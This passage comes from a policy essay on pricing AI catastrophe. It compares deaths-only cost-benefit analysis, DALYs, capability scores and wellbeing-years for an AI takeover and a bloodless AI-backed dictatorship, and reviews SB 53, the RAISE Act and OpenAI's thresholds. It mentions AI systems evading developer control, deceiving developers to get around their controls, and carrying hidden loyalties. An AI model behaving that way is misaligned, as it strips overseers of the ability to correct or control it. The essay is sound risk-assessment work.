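| Length of the period | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |
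| Value of future generations | 0 | 0 |

Jones takes the value of a life from American safety regulators, who use about $10 million, or 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left after the ten years, so Jones lowers the value to $7.5 million. After discounting, this is worth about 120 years of consumption. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of losing it is therefore worth 1.2 years of income. Money can remove only half the risk, so the typical person would pay up to 0.6 of a year's income to halve it.

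With these inputs, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of runs. It was zero in 33 percent of runs, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

Jones justifies his numbers partly by citing the survey of AI researchers, whose median estimates were 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. Those estimates include permanent disempowerment, while in his model an existential catastrophe always kills everyone. He could fairly reply that his much lower baseline of 1 percent leaves plenty of room for catastrophes that don't kill, although the survey didn't limit its questions to the next ten years.

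But suppose someone puts the total risk of existential catastrophe at 1 percent and thinks people would survive some of those catastrophes. Only the risk of the lethal ones should then enter Jones's model. Solving his equation for smaller risks, with the other inputs at their baseline values, shows how quickly the spending falls. The middle column repeats Shulman and Thornley's calculation, applying the same lethal shares to Ord's 10 percent estimate.

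| Share of AI catastrophes that kill | An American's risk of death per decade, after Shulman and Thornley | Best yearly spending in Jones's model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.03% | 15.8% of GDP |
| Half | 0.73% | 8.3% of GDP |
| A quarter | 0.59% | 0.6% of GDP |
| None | 0.45% | 0 |

The middle column never reaches zero because the risks of nuclear war and pandemics remain. In Jones's model, spending on prevention is not worthwhile when the lethal risk is below about 0.24 percent. Someone who expects four out of five AI catastrophes to kill no one would therefore spend nothing to prevent any of them.

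Jones also states a death-equivalent openly. In one version he includes future generations by adding as many future people as are alive now and valuing each future life at twice that of an average living American. This is equivalent to counting every death three times, and it raises the best amount to spend from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Readers who object to the factor of three can replace it with another number. An analyst could treat permanent loss of control in the same way, but would have much less evidence for the number than regulators have for the value of a life.

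### Why one might count only deaths

The best argument for counting deaths is that governments already know how to do it. American agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration, and courts have struck down rules that ignored the results. An official who proposes spending money on AI safety because it might save lives is using the method that the transport department uses for road safety. If the aim is instead to protect humanity's long-term potential, the official has to explain what that is worth and to whom.

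Shulman and Thornley also argue that appeals to future generations would justify too much. If losing all future people would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should accept enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from the world. Voters would reject this, and Shulman and Thornley think they would be entitled to. A case based on the deaths of living people doesn't depend on whether possible people count.

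Deaths alone may also justify far more spending than governments now allow. Shulman and Thornley describe measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They think these would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 330 million, that would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. With assumptions they find more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

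This part of their argument doesn't use the 1.03 percent, so the mistake about Ord's figure doesn't directly affect it. But it does depend on how many of the prevented catastrophes would have killed people. If half of the 0.1 points came from preventing catastrophes that would have killed no one, the conservative estimate of the benefit would drop to $323 billion, below the $400 billion ceiling on cost. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the benefit would still be well above the ceiling after the same cut.

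The case for AI work is stronger still, because it is expected to account for at most $10 billion of the cost. By the same conservative figures, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing 5 billion deaths. An analyst who thinks most AI takeovers would be bloodless could still accept this calculation and support the spending.

Another advantage of counting deaths is that people who disagree about nearly everything else agree that being killed is bad. People who support handing control to AI don't want to die because the handover goes wrong. They can support a policy based on deaths without first agreeing on whether losing control would be a catastrophe.

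### What the deaths cannot justify

The same method assigns no value to preventing a catastrophe in which nobody dies. Suppose two programmes cost $10 billion each. The first lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and the second lowers the chance of a permanent but bloodless dictatorship by 1 percentage point. With Shulman and Thornley's conservative values, the first would save an expected 33,000 American lives, worth about $117 billion. The second would be valued at zero, however much it lowered the chance of dictatorship, because it would save no lives.

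Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on costs and benefits to living people would reduce existential risk almost as much as one designed for the distant future, since both would fund the best measures first, and later measures achieve less. In their example, there is a 10 percent chance of an engineered pathogen outbreak and a 10 percent chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would reduce it by only another 0.25.

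This is convincing where the same work prevents both lethal and nonlethal catastrophes. Research that stops AI systems from seizing power is useful whether or not they would have killed anyone afterwards. It is much less convincing for lock-in. Checking AI systems for hidden loyalties to one person, or training them to refuse to help with coups, might save few lives in expectation, so a budget based on deaths could leave these measures out even if it funded every promising measure against a hostile AI system. Shulman and Thornley exclude from the comparison what they call pure longtermist goods, which barely help people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild.

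One proposal would justify government spending on refuges by counting what citizens would pay for them for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. This approach has some precedent. The Department of Justice has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Officials could also ask what people would pay to keep the power to replace their rulers. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis could then include loss of control, but it would have to count more than deaths.

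Counting deaths can even favour giving up control, as in the example of the healthy but powerless world. Jones's earlier work reached the surprising result that if AI reduces mortality, a fairly large risk of it killing everyone can be worth accepting. If the risk is instead a loss of control that kills no one, an analyst who counted only deaths would recommend going ahead however large the risk was.

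### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Laws on AI catastrophe also rely on casualty counts, though they include financial damage too. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk".

The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to one of two harms. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The other is more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must come from "a single incident", in which the model does at least one of three things:

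- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

Loss of control therefore counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably lead to the casualties or the property damage in a single incident.

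Some summaries misstate this test. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, lists the conditions correctly but then comments that the definition "also" includes behaviours such as evading the developer's control, as if these were an alternative to the casualties. A reader might conclude that California already regulates AI takeovers in which nobody is hurt. The opening synopsis of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) shortens the test to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a reader might think that serious injuries don't count.

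The property rule makes the definition broader than a count of deaths. Property includes intangible property, though not a fall in share prices. An AI system that escaped and emptied enough bank accounts could meet the definition without hurting anyone, and so could most sudden takeovers. The slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe probably wouldn't, because it involves no single incident and people may stay rich throughout. The law also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", which could exempt a president who changed the law first and then used AI to stay in power. It is also unclear whether the definition covers a model secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive, since the model may be deceiving its users but is arguably under its developer's control.

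The law sets a lower threshold for "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state within 15 days. Loss of control qualifies if it causes even one death or bodily injury. Even if nobody is hurt, developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. This provision is the closest the law comes to treating loss of control as important in itself, but "catastrophic risk" is still defined by the 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments had already narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

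An earlier version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The amended act copies California's definition, including the single-incident requirement and the exemption for the federal government, but gives developers only 72 hours to report. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

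Both laws in effect set an exchange rate between money and casualties. If $1 billion in damage is as serious as 50 deaths or serious injuries, each casualty is worth $20 million, more than the $11.8 million that the Department of Transportation used as its main value of a life in 2021. The legislators may not have intended this, but they put property and lives in the same definition and set no comparable threshold for loss of control.

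Companies set their own thresholds too, and these can be much higher. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says its safeguards also cover many smaller harms, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so the definition may soon change. OpenAI was still applying the framework in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

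OpenAI has a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). Its threshold is more than 50 "fatalities" or $1 billion in property losses, so it also leaves out the serious injuries in California's law. But it presents these deaths and losses as examples of severe harm, not as the whole definition, and it treats loss of control as a separate category.

Deaths and dollars are practical units for thresholds. A court can count deaths, but it would struggle to decide whether humanity had permanently lost meaningful influence over its future, and an independent court might no longer exist by then. The thresholds are also meant to apply before harm occurs. A company that checks whether its model could escape and steal a billion dollars is testing many of the abilities that a takeover would need.

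How well this works depends on what the company tests. In the highest of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. A model can reach that tier without harming anyone. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about AI improving itself. The document also lists "harmful manipulation", which includes undermining democratic processes, but OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it.

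## How the ranking of AI risk changes with what is counted

An analyst who uses DALYs to rank AI outcomes against problems such as heart disease has to give each outcome a number. An outcome's rank then depends partly on how likely it is and partly on which losses the analyst counts.

### Two AI events among three diseases

This section compares two outcomes. The first is an AI takeover that kills half of humanity in expectation, the share that Greenblatt estimated in his notes for Redwood Research. The second is a permanent dictatorship that a few people enforce with loyal AI systems and that kills nobody. The comparison assumes that each has a 0.1 percent chance a year, or about 1 percent a decade, the same as Jones's baseline for extinction. The probabilities are equal only so that any difference between the scores comes from what the analyst counts.

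As before, everyone alive has 40 healthy years left. The deaths from the takeover then come to:

0.1% × 4 billion people × 40 years = 160 million DALYs a year

The dictatorship scores zero. If the analyst treats both events as killing everyone, each scores 320 million.

The analyst can also subtract part of each year that people live without control of their future. The table subtracts 0.3 of a healthy year, which is also an assumption but is close to the Global Burden of Disease study's weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck. This adds 48 million DALYs to the takeover and gives the dictatorship 96 million.

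| DALYs a year (rank) | AI events: deaths only | AI events: everyone counted as dead | AI events: survivors lose 0.3 of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 193 million (1st) | 193 million (3rd) | 193 million (2nd) |
| Stroke | 157 million (3rd) | 157 million (4th) | 157 million (3rd) |
| Diabetes | 90.2 million (4th) | 90.2 million (5th) | 90.2 million (5th) |
| AI takeover (assumed 0.1% a year) | 160 million (2nd) | 320 million (joint 1st) | 208 million (1st) |
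| AI-backed dictatorship (assumed 0.1% a year) | 0 (5th) | 320 million (joint 1st) | 96 million (4th) |

The disease figures come from *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*. The table leaves out neonatal disorders and lower respiratory infections, which are also among the five largest causes. With these included, the takeover ranks third when only deaths count, and the dictatorship ranks sixth when survivors lose 0.3.

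The deaths-only column lowers the scores of the AI events more than those of the diseases, because it includes the burden of living with diabetes but not the burden of living under a dictator. Of the 90.2 million DALYs for diabetes, 44.2 million come from people living with the disease, so a strict count of deaths would roughly halve its score too.

The last column also raises the AI events' scores because it counts all 40 years of lost control in the year when control is lost, just as DALYs count all the years lost to a death in the year of the death. If an analyst counted the loss one year at a time, as the Global Burden of Disease study counts illness, the dictatorship's first year would score 2.4 million, far too low to rank among the 25 largest causes.

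### Break-even points

Let L be the share of a healthy year that each survivor loses every year. In millions of DALYs a year, the scores are:

Takeover: 160 + 160L

Dictatorship: 320L

The order changes at these values of L:

| Change in the order | Loss needed per survivor-year |
|---|---|
| Takeover passes heart disease | 0.21 |
| Dictatorship passes diabetes | 0.28 |
| Dictatorship passes stroke | 0.49 |
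| Dictatorship passes heart disease | 0.60 |
| Dictatorship passes takeover | More than 1 |

Two of these break-even points are close to the assumed 0.3, so a slightly different assumption could change the ranks in the last column. An analyst who chose 0.25 would put the dictatorship below diabetes. The takeover might not rank first either. The uncertainty interval for heart disease runs from 176 to 209 million DALYs, so the true break-even point could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.31.

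The last row doesn't depend on how many people the takeover kills. Survivors lose the same amount per year under either kind of ruler. The only difference is that the takeover also kills people, who each lose a full year per year. The dictatorship can therefore be worse only if living under it is worse than being dead.

This assumes that life is equally bad under both rulers, but it may not be. An AI system that cared slightly about people might leave the survivors comfortable, while a human dictator might enjoy humiliating his enemies. If the survivors of the takeover lost nothing, the dictatorship would rank above the takeover once L under the dictatorship exceeded 0.5. With L at 0.3 for both, the dictatorship would rank higher if it were 2.2 times as likely as the takeover.

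Counting the survivors also makes the takeover's score depend less on its death toll. If only deaths count, raising the toll from 25 to 90 percent of people multiplies the score by 3.6. If each survivor also counts as a loss of 0.3, the same increase raises the score from 152 million to 298 million, slightly less than double.

### People born under the dictatorship

These calculations stop after 40 years, but a permanent dictatorship would also rule people who haven't been born yet. If the population stays at 8 billion for 1,000 years and each person loses 0.3 of every year, the dictatorship alone scores:

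0.1% × 8 billion people × 1,000 years × 0.3 = 2.4 billion DALYs a year

That is about 12 times the burden of heart disease and not far below the 2.80 billion DALYs that all diseases and injuries cause together.

Extending the takeover to 1,000 years is harder, because many of the people who would have lived after it are never born. If the population stays at 4 billion and the analyst counts losses only to people who actually live, the takeover scores 1.36 billion a year, well below the dictatorship. This is strange, since the takeover kills 4 billion people and life afterwards is as bad as under the dictatorship. The dictatorship scores higher only because more people live under it.

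If the analyst also counts the lost healthy years of everyone who is never born, the takeover's total rises to 5.2 billion, and it is again the worse of the two events. Their order therefore depends on whether possible people count, which is where the total view and person-affecting views disagree. Both events rank far above heart disease either way.

### Ranking AI against diseases

Leaving out survivors' losses often doesn't change where AI ranks among diseases. If only deaths count, the takeover outranks heart disease when its yearly chance is above 0.121 percent. If survivors are also counted as losing 0.3 of each year, that threshold falls to 0.093 percent. The omission changes the order only when the yearly chance is between those two values, as the table's 0.1 percent is. At 1 percent a year, the deaths alone come to 1.6 billion DALYs, over eight times the total for heart disease,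 so an analyst who accepts that estimate can rank AI first without counting survivors' loss of freedom.

But this is less true for people who think mass death is unlikely. The forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected in 2023 allow a rough comparison. The table below spreads each group's median probabilities of these outcomes by 2100 evenly over 77 years. It counts 320 billion DALYs for extinction and 160 billion for the loss of half the population. For a world of low wellbeing, it counts a loss of 0.3 healthy years per person each year for 40 years.

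| Group | DALYs a year, deaths only | DALYs a year, with low wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 748 million | 785 million |
| Sceptics | 23 million | 104 million |

In the worried group's estimates, deaths alone put AI far ahead of every disease, and counting low wellbeing adds only 5 percent to the total. Counting low wellbeing more than quadruples the sceptics' total and moves AI from outside the 25 largest causes of DALYs to fourth place, just above lower respiratory infections.

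These sums are crude because they add medians and because Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask whether the misery would last 40 years. Still, they suggest that the omission matters most to people who doubt that AI will kill everyone.

### Ranking AI risks against each other

Leaving out harm to survivors affects the ranking of AI risks however likely each risk is. If only human deaths count, preventing a bloodless dictatorship scores zero whether its chance is 0.1 percent or 50 percent a year. Preventing peaceful lock-in and protecting a billion digital minds also score zero.

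People who set priorities by other methods reach very different conclusions. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled power concentration among the world's most pressing problems in its profile *Extreme power concentration*. It judges problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they seem. Its assessment of scale relies mainly on the political disempowerment of nearly everyone, the danger of tyranny and the likelihood that the harm would last. It knows of only a few dozen people working on the problem. The forum post announcing *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Davidson and colleagues, describes the threat as "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". A funder who counted only deaths could accept that the work is neglected and still see no reason to pay for it.

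A real dictatorship might well kill people, and the analyst could count those deaths. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. If a world dictatorship killed the same share of people and had a 0.1 percent chance of arising each year, it would score 80 million DALYs, slightly less than diabetes. But rulers whom nobody can remove may have less reason to kill, because they no longer need to frighten anyone, so a more secure dictatorship might get a lower score.

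The size of the survivors' loss is also disputable. The profile allows that AI could produce so much wealth that most people would live better than today's richest, if the rulers let them. Someone who cared only about living standards might then set the loss below zero and count the dictatorship as an improvement. The profile doesn't find this argument very convincing, and neither would anyone who agrees with Pettit about domination, but a single number for L can hide the disagreement.

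Human takeover and AI takeover also aren't independent, since a group that seized power might prevent an AI takeover. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, commenters considered a case where a human takeover loses a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover loses nearly all of it. One argued that raising the chance of a human takeover would then be good if the chance of an AI takeover were above 10 percent. This assumes that the added chance of a human takeover is taken from AI takeovers and good outcomes in proportion to how likely each is.

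The threshold is higher with the table's figures. Over 40 years, the dictatorship would cause 96 billion DALYs and the takeover 208 billion, so an analyst should prefer the dictatorship only if the chance of a takeover would otherwise be above 46 percent. But if only deaths count, the threshold falls to zero, and the analyst should prefer a bloodless dictatorship to even a one-in-a-million chance of a takeover.

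### Projects that save lives and leave control lost

The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of two projects that address the same event. One project builds shelters and stores food and medicine, which halves the expected death toll of a takeover, from 50 to 25 percent of people, but doesn't make a takeover less likely. The other improves the monitoring of AI systems, which cuts the chance of a takeover by 40 percent, from 0.1 to 0.06 percent a year.

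| DALYs averted a year | Deaths only | Survivors lose 0.3 of each year |
|---|---|---|
| Shelters and supplies | 80 million | 56 million |
| Monitoring AI systems | 64 million | 83 million |

The shelters score higher when only deaths are counted, although they leave people just as likely to lose control of their future for good. The people they save would then live under AI rule. If the analyst counts that as a harm, the shelters' score falls and the monitoring's rises. The order reverses when the harm is set at only 0.11 of a healthy year, so someone who thinks permanent disempowerment even slightly bad should probably choose the monitoring. The shelters would still be worth building if money remained, because surviving under AI rule may be much better than dying.

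The choice is harder when a plan reduces one AI risk but increases another. 80,000 Hours points out that a sole AI developer wouldn't have competitors pushing it to neglect safety, so concentrating AI development might make an AI takeover less likely. It might also make a dictatorship easier. A hypothetical plan to merge all advanced AI projects could halve the annual chance of an AI takeover to 0.05 percent but double the annual chance of a dictatorship to 0.2 percent.

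If only deaths count, the plan averts 80 million DALYs a year and adds none. With a loss of 0.3, it averts 104 million from the takeover and adds 96 million from the dictatorship, a net gain of 8 million. Above a loss of one third, it does more harm than good. According to the profile, it is unclear whether concentrating power would reduce other AI risks overall, since people racing to take charge might take more chances. That is a reason to doubt the assumed halving, but even if the halving is correct, a deaths-only score ignores the plan's main danger.

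### The objection that the numbers are invented

A critic can fairly say that nobody has measured the 0.3 and that an analyst could choose it to get any ranking. DALYs have a similar problem. In *Can the value choices in DALYs influence global priority-setting?*, Arnesen and Kapiriri (2004) recalculated the burden of major depression and of developmental disability due to malnutrition, using different disability weights, age weights and discount rates. Depression's share of the two conditions' combined burden fell from 86 to 10 percent.

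They proposed reporting the years lost to death and the years lived with a disease separately, without weights. For the AI events, the takeover would have 160 million years lost and 160 million lived without control, while the dictatorship would have no years lost and 320 million lived without control. These figures don't depend on the 0.3 weight, but the analyst still can't rank the events until somebody decides how the two kinds of year compare.

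The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are guesses and shouldn't guide policy. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from thousands of small ones, but there is no similar record for AI takeovers. They add that forecasters' records on other questions wouldn't show whom to trust on this one. In their example, two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives an answer below 1 percent. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better.

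This criticism applies equally to the deaths-only column, since its figure of 160 million also depends on the assumed 0.1 percent. Counting only deaths does not avoid the dispute about L either, because it amounts to setting L at zero.

Changing the probability tenfold in each direction shows which results depend on it:

| Assumed chance a year | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, deaths only | 16 million | 160 million | 1.6 billion |
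| Takeover, survivors lose 0.3 | 20.8 million | 208 million | 2.08 billion |
| Dictatorship, deaths only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dictatorship, survivors lose 0.3 | 9.6 million | 96 million | 960 million |
| Dictatorship over 1,000 years, loss of 0.3 | 240 million | 2.4 billion | 24 billion |

Over 40 years, the comparison with diseases depends much more on the probability than on L. Raising L from 0 to 1 only doubles the takeover's score, while the table covers a hundredfold range of probabilities. For any L between 0 and 1, both events rank below diabetes at 0.01 percent, and the takeover ranks above heart disease at 1 percent.

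If L stays between 0 and 1 and the two AI events are equally likely and equally bad to live under, the dictatorship can't outrank the takeover within the 40 years, so the critic is wrong that L can produce any ranking. The length of the dictatorship is much easier to abuse. A 1,000-year dictatorship outranks heart disease even at the lowest probability in the table, and at 0.1 percent a year, a loss of only 0.024 would be enough. An analyst who can choose any number of years can put the dictatorship above any disease, so the critic is right about that column.

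Multiplying both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change the order of the AI events, but the two estimates could be wrong by different factors. If a takeover has a 0.01 percent chance and a dictatorship 0.1 percent, the dictatorship ranks higher, at 96 million against 20.8 million for the takeover. The probabilities might also move in opposite directions, because engineers who learned to make AI systems obedient would make a takeover less likely and perhaps a dictatorship more likely. The order is more stable if only deaths count, since any takeover that kills people then outranks any dictatorship that kills no one. This stability is no advantage, because no evidence about the dictatorship's probability could change the order.

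A tenfold change is also a mild test, because forecasts of AI risk can differ by much more. Narayanan and Kapoor compare forecasts from AI experts and forecasting specialists that differ by at least a factor of 100. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a 250-fold gap between a concerned group at 25 percent and a sceptical one at 0.1 percent. He argues that a single probability hides how much an expert doesn't know.

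Lohn gives the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. Between one and four of the six sides have a star, and someone going by the visible sides might reasonably put the chance of rolling one at one third. Similarly, an analyst who puts the chance of a takeover at 0.1 percent may have strong evidence against it, or may have very little evidence, most of which points against it. The analyst would enter 160 million DALYs in either case. Lohn would also ask how strong the evidence is for and against, though he admits that the answers, like the probabilities, would be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

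Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that the policies should also work if the risk is high. Some projects, such as alignment audits, may meet both conditions. According to 80,000 Hours, these audits make it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with an AI system's aims, so they reduce the risk of both a takeover and a dictatorship. The audits would avert some DALYs in every column of the first table, and a funder could support them without choosing a value for L. But whether the plan to merge all AI projects does any good depends on that value.

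## Measures that could record what deaths and DALYs leave out

The loss of 0.3 healthy years for each year without control was an assumption. Health economists have asked people about a similar loss, and the answers suggest a smaller number.

### Capability questionnaires

The ICECAP-A is a short questionnaire that economists use to assess treatments and services that change more than people's health. It draws on Amartya Sen's idea that people's wellbeing depends on what they can do and be, which he called their capabilities. The questionnaire covers stability (feeling settled and secure), attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy (being independent), achievement and enjoyment. People rate themselves at one of four levels on each, from full capability to none.

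In *Scoring the ICECAP*, Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013) used interviews with 413 British adults to set a value for each level. Each respondent read descriptions of 16 imaginary lives, such as one with complete independence but hardly any friendship, and picked the best and worst thing about each. A level got a high value if people often picked it as the best thing and rarely as the worst.

| Capability | Full | Level 3 | Level 2 | None |
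|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.2221 | 0.1915 | 0.1013 | −0.0008 |
| Attachment | 0.2276 | 0.1890 | 0.0964 | −0.0239 |
| Autonomy | 0.1881 | 0.1560 | 0.0836 | 0.0063 |
| Achievement | 0.1811 | 0.1588 | 0.0909 | 0.0210 |
| Enjoyment | 0.1811 | 0.1540 | 0.0693 | −0.0026 |

A person's score is the sum of five values, one from each row. Someone with full capability scores 1 and someone with none scores 0. If a population loses all its autonomy but nothing else, each person's score becomes:

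1 − 0.1881 + 0.0063 = 0.8182

Each person therefore loses about 0.18 of a year of full capability every year, or 58 billion years in total for 8 billion people over 40 years. Flynn and colleagues suggest treating a dead person as having no capability, so if everyone died, the loss over the same period would be 320 billion years. By this measure, everyone permanently losing all autonomy is a little less than a fifth as bad as everyone dying.

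A year of full capability is a different unit from a healthy year, so this is only a rough check on the 0.3. But if an analyst used 0.18 instead, the AI-backed dictatorship would fall from 96 million to 58 million a year, well below diabetes, and the AI takeover would drop just below heart disease. If the regime also terrified people and they lost all their stability, the score would fall to 0.5953, a loss of 0.40 a year.

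The main problem is that "autonomy" here means personal independence. One example from Flynn and colleagues is a wheelchair that lets an older person get around without improving her health. A woman who can dress herself, drive to work and pay her own bills could truthfully say she is completely independent, even if nobody in her country can ever remove the government. She could score a perfect 1 in the healthy but powerless world. So 0.18 is the value of a loss of personal independence, which permanent disempowerment might not involve.

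The scoring also assumes that the value of each capability does not depend on the others, because the survey could not measure how they interact. Someone with no autonomy may find it hard to achieve anything she would call her own, but she can still score full marks for achievement. The values come from a British sample and may not suit other countries. Even within that sample, one group of 216 people cared most about attachment, while the other 197 cared most about stability, with autonomy close behind.

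The questionnaire is no better than DALYs at recording extreme suffering. Its lowest possible score is 0, the same as being dead, whereas some health scales allow negative values. It also leaves out digital minds and people who are never born. An analyst can add up the years under a lasting regime, but has to guess how many there will be.

### Wellbeing-years

Another approach is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10, and multiply the answer by time. One wellbeing-year (often called a WELLBY) is one point on this scale for one person for one year. The British Treasury's 2021 *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* valued it at £13,000, in 2019 prices, for judging public projects.

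Because the question covers life as a whole, people can take account of a lost vote, a lost job or a dead friend. Suppose that satisfaction averages 5.7, the figure for the median country in the 2023 forecasting study, and that a dictatorship reduces it to 3. Over 40 years, 8 billion people lose:

8 billion people × 2.7 points × 40 years = 864 billion wellbeing-years

Comparing this with mass death requires a neutral point, the rating at which a year of life is neither better nor worse than not being alive. Researchers disagree about where it lies. If it is 2, each year at 5.7 is worth 3.7 points, and killing everyone loses 1,184 billion wellbeing-years, more than the dictatorship does. If it is 5, each year at 5.7 is worth only 0.7 points, and killing everyone loses 224 billion, which makes the dictatorship almost four times as bad.

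Setting the neutral point of a 0-to-10 life satisfaction scale above 0 allows the total to count some lives as worse than nothing, which DALYs can't do. But nobody can answer below 0, which limits how negative a year can count. With a neutral point of 2, a year of torture counts as −2 at worst and a year of perfect satisfaction counts as +8, so one perfectly satisfied person would more than offset three people being tortured.

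The measure fails completely for people who are content without power. If the AI administrators raise average satisfaction from 5.7 to 9, the world gains 26.4 billion wellbeing-years every year, and the measure subtracts nothing for people's inability to replace the administrators. People give the same answer whether they are happy because their lives are good, because they have never known anything else, or because the administrators have drugged the water.

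Whether this is a failure depends on what wellbeing is. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a future full of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no real autonomy or growth. Someone who thinks only experience matters could consider this future excellent, while someone who thinks a good life also needs knowledge, friendship and achievement could think it had lost almost everything of value. The two would agree about most policies today, because money, schooling and medicine usually improve lives on both views, but they would disagree once a civilisation could design its own citizens.

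An analyst could in principle add the wellbeing-years of digital minds and future people, but both figures would be guesses. A company can train an AI system to report any level of satisfaction, and no one can survey future people.

### Seven kinds of damage in the UK's risk register

Governments that plan for emergencies already look beyond deaths. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment of the worst risks to the country. It covers 95 risks and scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and officials score each for likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Impact has seven dimensions. The examples below come from the previous edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), which used nearly the same list:

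| Dimension | What officials consider |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Deaths, injuries, illness, evacuations |
| Essential services | Disruption to healthcare, food, water, energy, transport and government services |
| Economic | Financial damage, lost working hours |
| Behavioural | Changes in how people behave, public outrage |
| Security | Effects on police, armed forces, borders and courts |
| International order | Damage to foreign relations, breaches of international law, displaced people |
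| Environmental | Damage to the environment |

This describes a disaster much better than a death toll does. A national power cut can rank as catastrophic even if it kills few people directly, because water, phones and transport would fail with it. The 2026 edition adds a risk of interference in democracy.

None of the seven dimensions measures whether people can still change their rulers, though. Public outrage comes closest, but a contented population would feel none, and government services might even improve.

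The scale also stops far below the catastrophes discussed here. In the 2025 edition, any event with more than 1,000 deaths gets the top fatality score of 5, whether it kills 1,001 people or everyone in Britain. This makes sense for emergency planning, since a hospital that is already overwhelmed can't do much more in a larger disaster, but it doesn't help compare a bad flood with extinction. Officials also focus mainly on harm within the UK and plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out very unlikely versions of a risk.

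The likelihood score would also be awkward, because officials judge accidents over five years and malicious acts over two. An AI takeover with a 0.1 percent chance a year, judged as an accident, would have about a 0.5 percent chance over five years and score 2. An AI-backed coup with the same yearly chance would be judged as a malicious act, so it would have just under a 0.2 percent chance over two years and score 1.

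The UK government doesn't give AI this kind of score. It separates acute risks, such as a fire or a terrorist attack, from chronic ones that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. It treats AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses it by a different method in a separate Chronic Risks Analysis. Departments must still show how AI could make acute risks worse, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

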